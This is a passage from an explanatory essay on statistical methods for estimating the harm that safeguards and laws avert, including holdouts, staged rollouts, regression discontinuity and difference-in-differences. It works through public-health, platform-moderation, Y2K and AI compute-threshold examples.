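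This correction overestimates incidents if a new law speeds up reporting. If a deadline raises the share of incidents reported within a month from 30 to 60 percent, the same 40 incidents produce 24 early reports. Dividing 24 by the old 30 percent gives an estimate of 80 incidents, so the law appears to have doubled the harm. Evaluators have to estimate the reporting delay separately for the periods before and after the law.

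The definition should also stay fixed throughout the period. When a law widens it, the evaluator can recode the old records under the new definition or, more often, count only the events that qualify under both. That requires the individual reports, which outsiders can't get under SB 53. California could solve this with little effort by publishing the count for each category and, for a few years after any amendment, totals under both definitions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that the state will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. An evaluator would also need some of that information to be public.

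The last repair, which best separates harm from reporting, is to use a second series that the reporting rules do not affect. Abraham and colleagues suggest insurance settlements, audit results and companies' internal records. In the robotaxi example, suppose that insurers paid 40 injury claims before the change and 60 after it, and that injured people were equally likely to claim in both periods. We can then recover every row of the table. Claims rose by half, so injuries did too. Recorded injuries tripled, so the reporting rate doubled. Trips also tripled, so the risk per trip halved.

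The method works only if the chance of a claim is constant, and a reporting law can change that too, for instance by telling injured people whom to sue. For AI-driven hacking, victims' own security logs are a possible second series, since their contents don't depend on what a developer must report. But these logs can be used to measure AI harm only if someone can work out which intrusions an AI carried out. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion by itself, according to the public broadcaster KQED. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own testing.

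## Randomized holdouts and staged rollouts

Even a perfect count of harm covers only what happened with the response in place. The best way to estimate what would have happened without it is to let chance decide who gets the response. Wealth, the confounder in the heat-wave example, cannot influence a coin toss, and neither can any other trait of a town or a person, including traits that nobody has thought to measure. If a company tosses a coin for each user, careful and reckless users end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions. On average, then,

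$$E[Y(0) \mid \text{treated}] = E[Y(0) \mid \text{untreated}].$$

The company can count the harm in the untreated group and use it as an unbiased estimate of the harm the treated group would have suffered without the safeguard. The groups still differ by chance, but the usual confidence interval accounts for that error.

In the simplest version, a user-level holdout, the company withholds the safeguard from a randomly chosen group of users. This works best when the safeguard acts on one user at a time and the evaluator can trace the harm to that user.

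### Asking people to reconsider a reply

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to send a reply that its software classified as offensive. The user could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, report the results in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). Users entered the experiment the first time they wrote such a reply, which excluded the many people the prompt could not affect. Half of these users, chosen at random, never saw the prompt.

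The experiment lasted six weeks and enrolled 219,052 users. Users in the holdout sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies, and those in the treatment group sent 5.80, or 6.4 percent fewer. Multiplying the difference of 0.40 by the 109,501 treated users gives about 44,000 offensive replies averted, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 27,000 to 60,000. Total replies did not fall significantly, so the prompt did not work by making people reply less overall.

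Twitter could not have calculated this number from its logs of what users did with the prompt. Users sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22 percent and canceled 9 percent. In a sample of 100 edits, only 37 made the reply less offensive, and 18 just disguised a swear word with asterisks or something similar. The logs also omit replies that users never wrote, and treated users wrote about 13,000 fewer replies that would have triggered the prompt. According to the paper's table, 13 percent fewer users in the treatment group wrote five or more such replies, but its discussion gives the figure as 20 percent.

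The effect may not last. Users canceled 11 percent of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that some users had started to reconsider before pressing the button, but learning to ignore the prompt would produce the same decline.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a similar idea for chatbots without a holdout. Participants used chatbots for a week with an extension that only recorded their conversations, then for a second week in which it also flagged potentially concerning answers. A change between the weeks could come from the flags, different tasks, or participants getting used to being watched. Withholding flags from a random half of participants in the second week would have separated the effect of the flags from the other two.

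### A safeguard that backfired

Holdouts can also reveal that a safeguard does harm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms, which recruited 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10 percent of users, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign, late-night use in this treatment group rose by 14.75 percent, and total use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

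Luo and colleagues think the recommendation algorithm had been showing some users too little celebrity content and began showing them more after updating on their reactions to the reminders. This explanation has weaker evidence than the effect itself, because the platform randomized the reminders but not the algorithm's later updates.

Only 18.5 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, but the evaluator has to compare the whole treatment group with the whole control group, as randomly assigned. Comparing only the users who received a reminder with everyone else would be misleading, because people who are on the app at 3 a.m. use it more at night anyway.

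### Assigning whole groups

User-level assignment fails when treating one person also protects others, as with vaccination. The remedy is to assign whole clusters, such as villages or schools, so that most of the indirect protection stays within the treated clusters.

Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, randomized the timing of vaccination in Guinea during the West African epidemic. When a laboratory confirmed a case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, a "ring" of typically about 80 people. The trial randomly assigned each ring to vaccination immediately or 21 days later only after the team had closed the list, so staff could not choose a ring's members to suit its assignment.

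Between April and July 2015, the trial randomly assigned 51 rings to immediate vaccination and 47 to delayed vaccination. It counted only cases that began at least ten days after assignment, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them. The first ten days served as a placebo test, with 20 cases among eligible people in the immediate rings and 21 in the delayed ones. After that, there were no cases among the 2,119 people who had been vaccinated immediately, compared with 16 among the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings.

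At the delayed rings' rate, the 2,119 people would have had about 11 cases. But they had all agreed to vaccination, whereas the 3,096 people in delayed rings included some who refused, so randomization alone did not determine who was in each group. A fairer comparison uses the 1,435 people in delayed rings who consented at the first visit. Ten of them fell ill, which implies about 15 cases averted among the 2,119.

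The vaccine's estimated efficacy was 100 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 68.9 to 100. For everyone in the rings, including children and others who could not receive the vaccine, the estimated reduction was 64.6 percent. Evaluating the vaccination campaign requires the 64.6 percent figure, although the trial was too small to estimate it precisely.

Clusters reduce precision because people in the same ring share a source of infection. All 16 cases came from seven rings. The usual correction multiplies the required number of people by

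$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where m is the number of people per cluster and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 66 eligible people per ring and the trial's ρ of 0.035, the factor is about 3.3.

### Random order of rollout

If everyone will eventually get the response but not all at once, the evaluator can randomize who gets it first. In this design, called a stepped wedge, every cluster starts without the response and clusters adopt it in random order. It suits safeguards that need staff or training in each place.

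The main danger is a change over time, because observations without the response come from earlier dates on average, as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains. Suppose harm is falling everywhere by 10 incidents a month and a new safeguard does nothing:

| Month | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
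| 1 | 90 (on) | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 (on) | 80 (on) | 80 |
| 3 | 70 (on) | 70 (on) | 70 (on) |

The average is 93 with the safeguard off and 77 with it on, so a naive comparison shows an 18 percent reduction even though the safeguard has no effect. Comparing regions within the same month correctly shows no reduction.

The order in which wards receive a safeguard should be random. If managers start with the best-prepared wards, or with those that have the most harm, those differences confound the estimate of the safeguard's effect. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a hospital trial whose investigators decided against randomizing the wards for ethical and logistical reasons.

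The Gambia introduced infant vaccination against hepatitis B in stages from 1986 to 1990. The trial covered 124,577 infants in 40 areas that began vaccinating at different times (Peto, Mendy and colleagues, 2014, *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B*). Infants born in the same year could be vaccinated in one area and not in another, which gave the researchers a comparison group of the same age.

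### Switching a safeguard on and off

Some safeguards, such as a limit on how fast messages can spread through a network, affect a whole system at once, so there may be no separate clusters to assign. A switchback experiment turns the safeguard on and off for the entire system in randomly chosen periods and compares the on and off periods. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that these experiments tend to be noisy because their precision depends on the number of periods rather than the number of users.

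Switchbacks also suffer from carryover, where the effect of one period continues into the next. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that, under its model, the error of a simple switchback shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the number of periods. Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as many periods, compared with four times as many without carryover. Discarding the observations just after each switch recovers most of the lost precision, but only if the effect fades quickly. A switchback would have been useless for the sleep reminders, which were still raising use weeks after they stopped.

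### How many users a rare harm requires

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule for the size of an experiment that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe as widely adopted in industry. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 16s²/d² people, where s² is the variance of the outcome. When a harm befalls a small share p of users, the variance is almost equal to p, so

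$$n \approx \frac{16p}{d^2}.$$

Suppose a harm befalls one user in a million and a safeguard halves it. Then

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 10^{-6}}{(0.5 \times 10^{-6})^2} = 64 \text{ million users per group.}$$

Lehr takes p as the average of the two groups' rates, which lowers the figure to 48 million. Using 64 million raises the chance of detection to about 90 percent. If the safeguard prevented only a tenth of the harm, each group would need about 1.5 billion people. A company that wants a small holdout can enlarge the treated group instead, but to detect the halving, the holdout would still need about 31 million people even with unlimited treated users.

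Enrolling people at higher risk can reduce these numbers. According to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, Ebola transmission was waning by the time vaccine trials were ready to start. About 0.13 percent of the population of the three worst-affected countries caught the disease, but 0.9 percent of the people in the rings did. For a given percentage reduction, a rate seven times as high cuts the required sample to a seventh, before the correction for clusters. A chatbot company could restrict an experiment to users whose past conversations suggest a high risk, though it would then learn the effect only for those users.

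The same rule helps in interpreting a result of "no effect". *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two experiments on the neighborhood platform Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The first filter hid comments only after someone reported them, and cut views of offensive comments by 12 percent. The second scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent. Neither filter significantly changed how much users visited, read or wrote, and neither reduced the number of offensive posts or comments they wrote.

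The evidence on offensive writing is weaker than the title suggests. In the second experiment, the average user wrote 0.002 offensive comments, with a standard deviation of about 0.055. Turning Lehr's rule around, the smallest difference that 50,000 users per group can reliably detect is

$$d = \frac{4s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{4 \times 0.055}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 0.001,$$

or half the average. The filter could have reduced offensive comments by a quarter and the experiment would probably have missed it. Grüning and Katsaros also ran Bayesian tests that favored no effect, but on samples of only 1,000 users. The same test favored no effect on views of offensive comments, which the filter had cut by about 70 percent.

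### Counting something more common

Evaluators often avoid enormous samples by measuring an intermediate outcome, a more frequent event that can lead to the harm. In the Gambia, Peto and colleagues tested young adults for chronic hepatitis B infection, a major cause of liver cancer. They found it in 0.8 percent of the fully vaccinated and 12.4 percent of the unvaccinated, an efficacy of 94 percent. According to *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, results on liver cancer itself had not appeared by 2022, more than thirty years after the trial began.

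An intermediate outcome misleads when the response affects the harm by another route. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* calls the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial a classic example, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with an intermediate outcome as their main measure overstate health benefits by more than 40 percent.

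Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, measured both kinds of outcome on Reddit. They invited people whose comments moderators had removed as toxic to talk with an AI chatbot about their behavior, while a control group agreed to take part but had no conversation. In a sample of the conversations, 21 percent of participants engaged in some self-reflection, and some expressed remorse. But toxic behavior over the next month did not differ significantly from the control group's, so an evaluator who counted only expressions of remorse would have reported a success that the behavioral data did not show. With 893 participants divided among five versions of the chatbot and a control group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

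The best way to judge whether an intermediate outcome can stand in for the harm is to check earlier experiments that measured both. If safeguards that reduced the intermediate outcome also reduced the harm, and by a predictable amount, the evaluator has some reason to rely on the intermediate outcome when testing the next safeguard.

### Who goes without

The obvious objection to a holdout is that it leaves people exposed to a harm the company believes it can prevent. In the example of the one-in-a-million harm, we would expect a holdout of 48 million people to include 24 victims whom the safeguard would have protected. *The ring vaccination trial* explains that concern about leaving vulnerable people unprotected ruled out a placebo in Guinea, so the designers delayed vaccination for the comparison group instead. An independent board ended the random assignment after four months because the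 early results were good, though short of the statistical threshold set in advance, and few new cases remained to study.

A good reply is available when capacity is limited, because some people must then go without anyway. The Guinea teams formed no ring around 281 of the 476 cases during the trial, mostly in the early months when staff were still in training. If a team can vaccinate only half of the rings this week, drawing lots protects as many people as any other arbitrary choice would, and it also produces evidence. (Choosing the rings at highest risk might protect more, if the team can identify them.)

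The reply applies to an AI safeguard that needs human reviewers, but not to a filter that a company can switch on for everyone in an afternoon. Withholding such a filter from some users is justified only if there is real doubt about whether it works. The sleep reminders show that such doubt can be reasonable, since users who went without them spent less of the night on the app than users who got them.

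### Harm outside the comparison

A holdout can also miss harm to third parties. Suppose a chatbot safeguard stops treated users from writing scam messages that would have gone to treated users, untreated users and people who have never used the chatbot. Losses fall equally among treated and untreated users, so comparing the two groups shows no effect. The evaluator has to attribute each loss to the user who caused it, which is often impossible. Twitter could make a similar attribution because replies are public. Among replies to prompted tweets from people outside the experiment, 2.9 percent were offensive when a treated user wrote the tweet, compared with 3.1 percent when a holdout user did.

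Attackers who switch accounts cause the opposite error. Imagine 200 scammers who each defraud 10 people, with half of them in the holdout. The safeguard blocks all 100 treated scammers, but 60 of them open new accounts until one lands in the holdout. Accounts in the holdout then defraud 1,600 people and treated accounts defraud none, so the safeguard appears to work perfectly, even though it only reduced the number of victims from 2,000 to 1,600. Other scammers may move to a different service, a response to moderation that *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) describes. The company's data would count their victims there as averted.

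Evaluators can reduce the first kind of switching by assigning people rather than accounts to groups, linking accounts that share a device or a payment card. Assigning whole countries keeps more attackers and victims in the same group but leaves few units to compare. Neither method shows what happens on a competitor's service, so evaluators need outside records for that, such as police reports or bank fraud claims.

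## Regulatory thresholds and regression discontinuity

Legislatures rarely choose at random who must obey a law, but many laws apply only on one side of a cutoff, such as an age, weight or height. People just on either side of the cutoff often differ little except in whether the law covers them. A regression discontinuity design uses those just outside the law's coverage to estimate the harm that those just inside would have suffered without the law.

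Suppose a city requires fire inspections for buildings over 50 meters. Skyscrapers have more fires than cottages for many reasons, but a 51-meter building is much like a 49-meter one. If fires drop abruptly at 50 meters, the inspections are the likely cause. The estimate is the size of the jump at the cutoff:

$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \; - \; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

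Here Y is the harm, X is the variable the rule uses (height) and c is the cutoff. When the rule applies above the cutoff, averted harm per unit is −τ. The identifying assumption is that without the rule, harm would change smoothly at c. *Antenatal corticosteroid administration and early school age child development* applies this method to a drug doctors recommend before 34 weeks of pregnancy. Because the 34-week cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, infants just on either side of it should be highly similar except in their chance of receiving the drug.

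### Bandwidth, fitted lines and bunching

A city has few buildings of almost exactly 50 meters, so the evaluator has to include others further away. The distance covered on each side is the bandwidth. Say that 1,000 buildings of height x would have x fires a year without inspections, and that inspections prevent 10 of them:

| Bandwidth | Average fires below the cutoff | Average fires above | Difference in averages | Gap between fitted lines |
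|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 meters | 40 | 50 | +10 | −10 |
| 5 meters | 47.5 | 42.5 | −5 | −10 |
| 2 meters | 49 | 41 | −8 | −10 |

With a wide bandwidth, the difference in averages makes the inspections look harmful because taller buildings have more fires anyway. Local regression removes this error by fitting a separate line on each side and measuring the gap between them at the cutoff:

$$Y = \alpha + \tau D + \beta (X - c) + \gamma D (X - c) + \varepsilon, \qquad |X - c| \le h,$$

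where h is the bandwidth and D is 1 for units under the rule and 0 for the rest. The lines are right at every bandwidth in this example only because fires rise in a straight line with height. If the true relationship curves, a wide bandwidth gives a biased answer and a narrow one leaves few observations. Fitting lines also costs precision. With evenly spread data, the standard error is about twice that of a simple difference in averages, so the evaluator needs four times as many units.

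The design can fail if people choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. A builder might stop at 49 meters to avoid inspections. If builders who use bad wiring do this most, buildings just below the cutoff become unusually dangerous, and the inspections look more effective than they are. Evaluators check for this by looking for bunching, meaning too many units on one side of the cutoff and too few on the other. The economist Justin McCrary published the standard version of the test in 2008.

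### Deaths at the twenty-first birthday

The legal drinking age suits a regression discontinuity design because people can't change their date of birth to reach it sooner. The ban applies below the cutoff, so a jump in deaths at 21 measures harm that the ban had been averting. Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found that the US death rate rises by 9 percent at 21. Deaths in motor vehicle accidents rise by 14 percent, suicides by 15 percent, and alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30 percent. The suicide analysis covered people aged 19 to 22 between 1997 and 2004, according to the review *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*.

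Many Americans drink before they turn 21, so the birthday changes drinking only in part. Economists call this a fuzzy design. Carpenter and Dobkin found a 21 percent increase in the number of days on which people drink. Dividing the 9 percent increase in deaths by 21 percent gives about 0.4 percent more deaths for each 1 percent more drinking days. The division also assumes that turning 21 affects deaths only through drinking. But federal law lets people buy handguns from licensed dealers at 21, which could account for some of the additional suicides, though not for the jump in alcohol overdoses.

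Huh and Reif (2021) used the same design at the minimum driving age, where total deaths rise by 5.84 per 100,000, or 15 percent. Motor vehicle deaths account for 4.92 of that increase, and poisonings, mostly drug overdoses, account for 0.31. An evaluator who counted only crashes would have missed the poisonings.

These estimates are all effects at the cutoff, and applying them to other ages requires a further argument. DeSimone, who studied alcohol-induced deaths from 2007 to 2015, concludes that lowering the drinking age would substantially raise such deaths among those newly allowed to drink. That is plausible, but it assumes that 18-year-olds would react to legal alcohol much as 21-year-olds do. The jump at 21 also can't show how many deaths the ban prevents permanently. If the first year of legal drinking is dangerous at any age, a higher drinking age only postpones some deaths.

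### Babies who weigh exactly 1,500 grams

Many US hospitals give extra care to newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams. In 2010 the economists Douglas Almond, Joseph Doyle, Amanda Kowalski and Heidi Williams compared about 202,000 infants within 85 grams of that cutoff. Lighter babies usually do worse, but first-year mortality was 9.5 deaths per 1,000 lower just below the cutoff than just above it, so the extra care seemed to save lives.

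Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, traced the result to rounding in the recorded birth weights. Some hospitals recorded weights only to the nearest 100 grams or the nearest ounce. Infants recorded at multiples of 100 grams were more likely to have poor mothers and to be in bad health, and they died more often than infants of nearly the same weight. Babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams, or at 53 ounces (1,503 grams), fall just outside the category that gets extra care. High mortality among these babies would make the extra care given below 1,500 grams look effective even if it did nothing.

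Barreca and colleagues repeated the analysis without the rounded weights, a method they call a "donut" because it cuts a hole in the data. The intervals below follow from their standard errors:

| Infants included | Number | Deaths averted per 1,000 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,078 | 9.5 | 0.3 to 18.7 |
| Without multiples of 100 grams | 198,534 | 5.4 | −0.7 to 11.5 |
| Without multiples of 100 grams or whole ounces | 53,974 | 0.0 | −9.8 to 9.8 |

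Removing fewer than 2 percent of the infants cut the estimate by more than 40 percent, which is alarming for a design that is supposed to compare near-identical groups. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because its interval still includes the original 9.5. (The standard errors become much smaller when Barreca and colleagues group the infants by ounce.)

I find their placebo test more persuasive. They looked for the same effect at every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000, most of which have no medical significance. With a bandwidth of 30 grams, infants just below the line appeared to do better at all 21 cutoffs, on all four measures of mortality. The measures overlap, since a death on the first day is also a death in the first year. Still, a care rule at 1,500 grams can't explain an apparent effect at 2,300 grams.

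The original study ran a bunching test and found no significant jump at the threshold (the estimate was −2,100, with a standard error of 1,500). The test is meant to detect people choosing their side of the threshold, which nobody was doing here. The spike in births at 1,500 grams also looked harmless because there were similar spikes at 1,400 and 1,600. It would have helped to check whether the babies in the spikes differed in health or background from babies of nearby weights.

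In *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011), Almond, Doyle and colleagues replied that their estimates shrink but remain large when they exclude the infants near the cutoff. They found the effect mainly in "low-quality" hospitals, where excluding those infants barely changed its size. The extra care may well help in some places. In *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (2013), Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson found lower mortality and higher test scores among children in Chile and Norway who received extra care under a birth-weight rule. But the figure of 9.5 per 1,000 for the United States as a whole is too sensitive to a few rounded weights to rely on.

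### Too few models near the line

Some AI laws have cutoffs too. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the state laws in California and New York use a cutoff of 10²⁶. An evaluator could in principle compare the harm from models just above and just below each cutoff.

There are few models to compare. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, including 2 above 10²⁶. That leaves about 28 in the tenfold range just above the EU cutoff. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 8 would be within a factor of two of the cutoff. For the higher cutoff, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with 10 in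 its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. These totals include models far above the cutoff, which are of little use here.

Suppose an evaluator finds 10 comparable models on each side, and the outcome is whether a model causes at least one serious incident in a year. If about half of them do, the standard deviation is 0.5, and Lehr's rule gives the smallest difference that the evaluator can reliably detect:

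$$d = \frac{4 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.63.$$

For a simple comparison of averages to detect an effect, the law would have to cut the share of models with an incident by 63 percentage points, for instance from 80 percent to 17. Fitting a line on each side of the cutoff doubles the required cut to 126 points, which is impossible. With fitted lines, detecting a 20-point cut would take about 400 models on each side, and detecting a cut in rarer harms would take far more. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, including those far from the cutoff.

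### Which side is a model on?

Many AI companies don't disclose how much compute they used, whereas birth certificates give an exact date. Epoch AI had a training-compute figure for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it recorded for 2023. If outside estimates are typically off by a factor of two, a model with an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ has about a 40 percent chance of being below the EU cutoff. Errors like this turn a sharp jump into a gradual slope, so the evaluator could find nothing at the cutoff even if the law had a large effect. Rounding could also be a problem, because a company that reports "about 10²⁵" puts its model right on the cutoff, as the cheap scales did with babies.

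The legal compute count can also differ from the evaluator's. According to an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, the EU Act includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, while Epoch AI's estimates exclude it. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating this data took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining. A model with a similar proportion, listed at 0.9 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's data, could be above the legal threshold.

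Developers also choose how much compute they use, a problem that better records would not solve. A company can plan a training run to end at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and make up for much of the lost scale in other ways. The same article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it with extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o answered 48 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly and o1 answered 77 percent, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Companies can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, because regulators usually count only the small model's training.

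A developer who wants to avoid the law has more reason to use these techniques, so models just below the cutoff may be unusually capable for their compute. Harm from those models would then be a poor estimate of the harm that models just above the cutoff would have caused without the law. If the models below the cutoff cause more harm because they are more capable, the comparison overstates the law's benefit. The techniques would only add noise if they were equally common on both sides.

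Spillover would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A company with one model above the threshold may use the same safety procedures for its smaller models, which makes models on the two sides look alike even if the law improved both.

It would also be hard to say which rule caused a jump. The California and New York laws both start at 10²⁶, and a company that sells in both states must follow both, so the jump would measure their combined effect. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so crossing the threshold changes less for a startup. The EU cutoff is not perfectly sharp either, because the European Commission can designate a model below it.

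Even a precise and unbiased estimate would apply only to models near the threshold. Training compute for frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Kumar and Manning, and Google's Gemini Ultra was already at five times the EU threshold in 2023. The Act's effect on a model at 10²⁵ FLOP is weak evidence of its effect on the most capable models, which are the most likely source of catastrophic harm.

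### What the cutoffs could still reveal

Evaluators could test whether the laws change what developers build by looking for bunching at the cutoffs. If companies are avoiding the EU duties, there should be a cluster of models just under 10²⁵ and a gap just above. Kumar and Manning thought the rules might make companies less willing to release models in scope, and gave this as a reason their forecast might be too high. This was a prediction made in April 2025, before the EU duties applied, and is not evidence of bunching at either cutoff.

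A small sample could reveal only heavy bunching. Among 20 models near the threshold, chance alone would produce a split of 13 to 7 or more uneven about a quarter of the time. A split of 15 to 5 would reach the usual 5 percent significance level, but only on the assumption that models would otherwise be equally common on both sides. A cluster would be more convincing if it appeared only after the duties began and no similar cluster appeared at placebo cutoffs such as 3 × 10²⁴. Even then, it would not show whether the smaller models were any safer.

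Published safety practices are a more promising outcome to study than incidents, because every model either has a public risk assessment or does not. If 9 of 10 models above the threshold had one and only 2 of 10 below it did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence would be weaker if a few companies had made most of the models, because one company's models tend to share a policy. A risk assessment is also an intermediate outcome rather than a measure of harm.

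The European Commission could make both tests easier by collecting exact compute totals for models on both sides of the cutoff and publishing the number of models in each narrow band of compute. A notification rule that covers only models above the cutoff wouldn't collect the totals below it. A moving cutoff might also reduce avoidance. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expect it to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. Developers would find it harder to aim just below this cutoff, because a rival's larger run could move it before they finished. But with so few models a year, an evaluator could still measure only a very large effect.

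## Comparing jurisdictions that act at different times

Most laws have no cutoff that separates similar people or products, but countries and states differ in whether and how soon they act on a warning. The simplest way to use these differences is to compare harm in places that acted with harm in places that did little. In the well-known case of the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, this comparison supports a narrower conclusion than people suppose.

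Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on January 1, 2000 they could treat the year as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and telephone networks might fail together. American government and business spent about $100 billion preparing, according to an official estimate in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Nothing serious went wrong in the United States, but neither did it in Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and repairs covered only critical systems, or in Eastern Europe, which had almost ignored the problem.

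*The Y2K scare* (2004), by the economist John Quiggin, concludes that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs achieved little and that organizations should have fixed most systems only when they failed. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999, partly because many organizations' fiscal year 2000 began then. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs. This is a good argument against the spending of late 1999, but a weaker one against the earlier repairs, which may have prevented failures in 1999.

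Defenders of the spending reply that late starters benefited from work done elsewhere. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US effort, said in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that it took about a year of testing to establish that elevators were safe, and that a country that started late could skip the tests. Software companies often gave away repairs, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that these patches protected people around the world who had not prepared. Motorola helped more directly by paying overtime for staff to support paging and radio networks in Italy over the New Year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

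Quiggin answers that the case for spending had rested on checking vast numbers of devices, which nobody could do from abroad. If relying on other countries' work was enough for Italy, Australia could have done the same instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars.

That last point is strong for Australia, but it doesn't extend to the whole world. Italy's record is evidence of what happens to a country that does little while others spend heavily, but we can't use it to tell what would have happened if nobody had made the repairs, because every country had access to repairs made elsewhere. This spillover makes the spending look less useful than it was.

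Tests on unrepaired systems avoid the problem because they don't depend on a second country. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas 2017) describes how Chrysler set an assembly plant's clocks to December 31, 1999. The security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10 percent used dates and 4 percent of those had problems, or about three controllers. Such tests show that some systems would have failed, but not how much harm would have followed, since Chrysler, for example, could presumably have opened the doors by hand.

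### Subtracting the other place's change

Italy relied less on computers than the United States did, so it would probably have had fewer Y2K failures even if neither country had prepared. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences like this by comparing changes in harm instead of levels. It can't be applied to Y2K, which happened only once and has no earlier period for comparison, but it can be used for harms that recur.

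Suppose one state passes a safety law and its neighbor does not. With invented numbers, annual deaths are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 120 | 130 | +10 |
| State without the law | 80 | 110 | +30 |
| Difference | +40 | +20 | −20 |

Comparing the two states after the law makes it look harmful, since the state that passed it has 20 more deaths. Comparing that state with its own past also makes the law look harmful, since deaths rose by 10. But deaths rose by 30 next door. If they would have risen by 30 in the first state too, it would have had 150 deaths without the law, and the law averted 20:

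$$(130 - 120) - (110 - 80) = -20.$$

The "if" is the parallel trends assumption. In symbols,

$$E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid \text{law}] = E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid \text{no law}].$$

The two states can start at different levels of harm, as long as whatever causes the difference would have added the same number of deaths in both periods. Another change in only one state, such as a recession or a second law, invalidates the estimate.

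The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. Deaths in the neighboring state rose by 30, or 37.5 percent. If deaths in the first state would have risen by the same percentage without the law, there would have been 165, and the law averted 35. When the states start at different levels and the harm is changing, their trends can't be parallel in both the number of deaths and the percentage change, so an evaluator has to choose one and give a reason.

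### When states pass the same law in different years

States rarely all act at once. Economists call this staggered adoption, and it seems helpful because each state can serve as a comparison for the others. For years, the usual way to analyze such data was a regression with a separate constant for each place and each year, known as two-way fixed effects:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

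Y is the harm in state i in year t. The α terms account for lasting differences between states, and the λ terms account for changes common to all states. D is 1 when the state has the law and 0 otherwise, so β is meant to capture the law's effect.

With only two states and two years, β is the same as the calculation above. With staggered adoption it can go badly wrong if the law's effect grows over time. Suppose that harm would stay at 100 in both of the following states without the law, and that the law prevents 10 deaths in its first year and 50 in its second:

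| Year | Early state | Late state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 (law) | 100 |
| 3 | 50 (law) | 90 (law) |

The law saves 70 lives in total, including some in every state and year where it applies. But the regression gives β = +10, which would mean the law causes 10 additional deaths a year.

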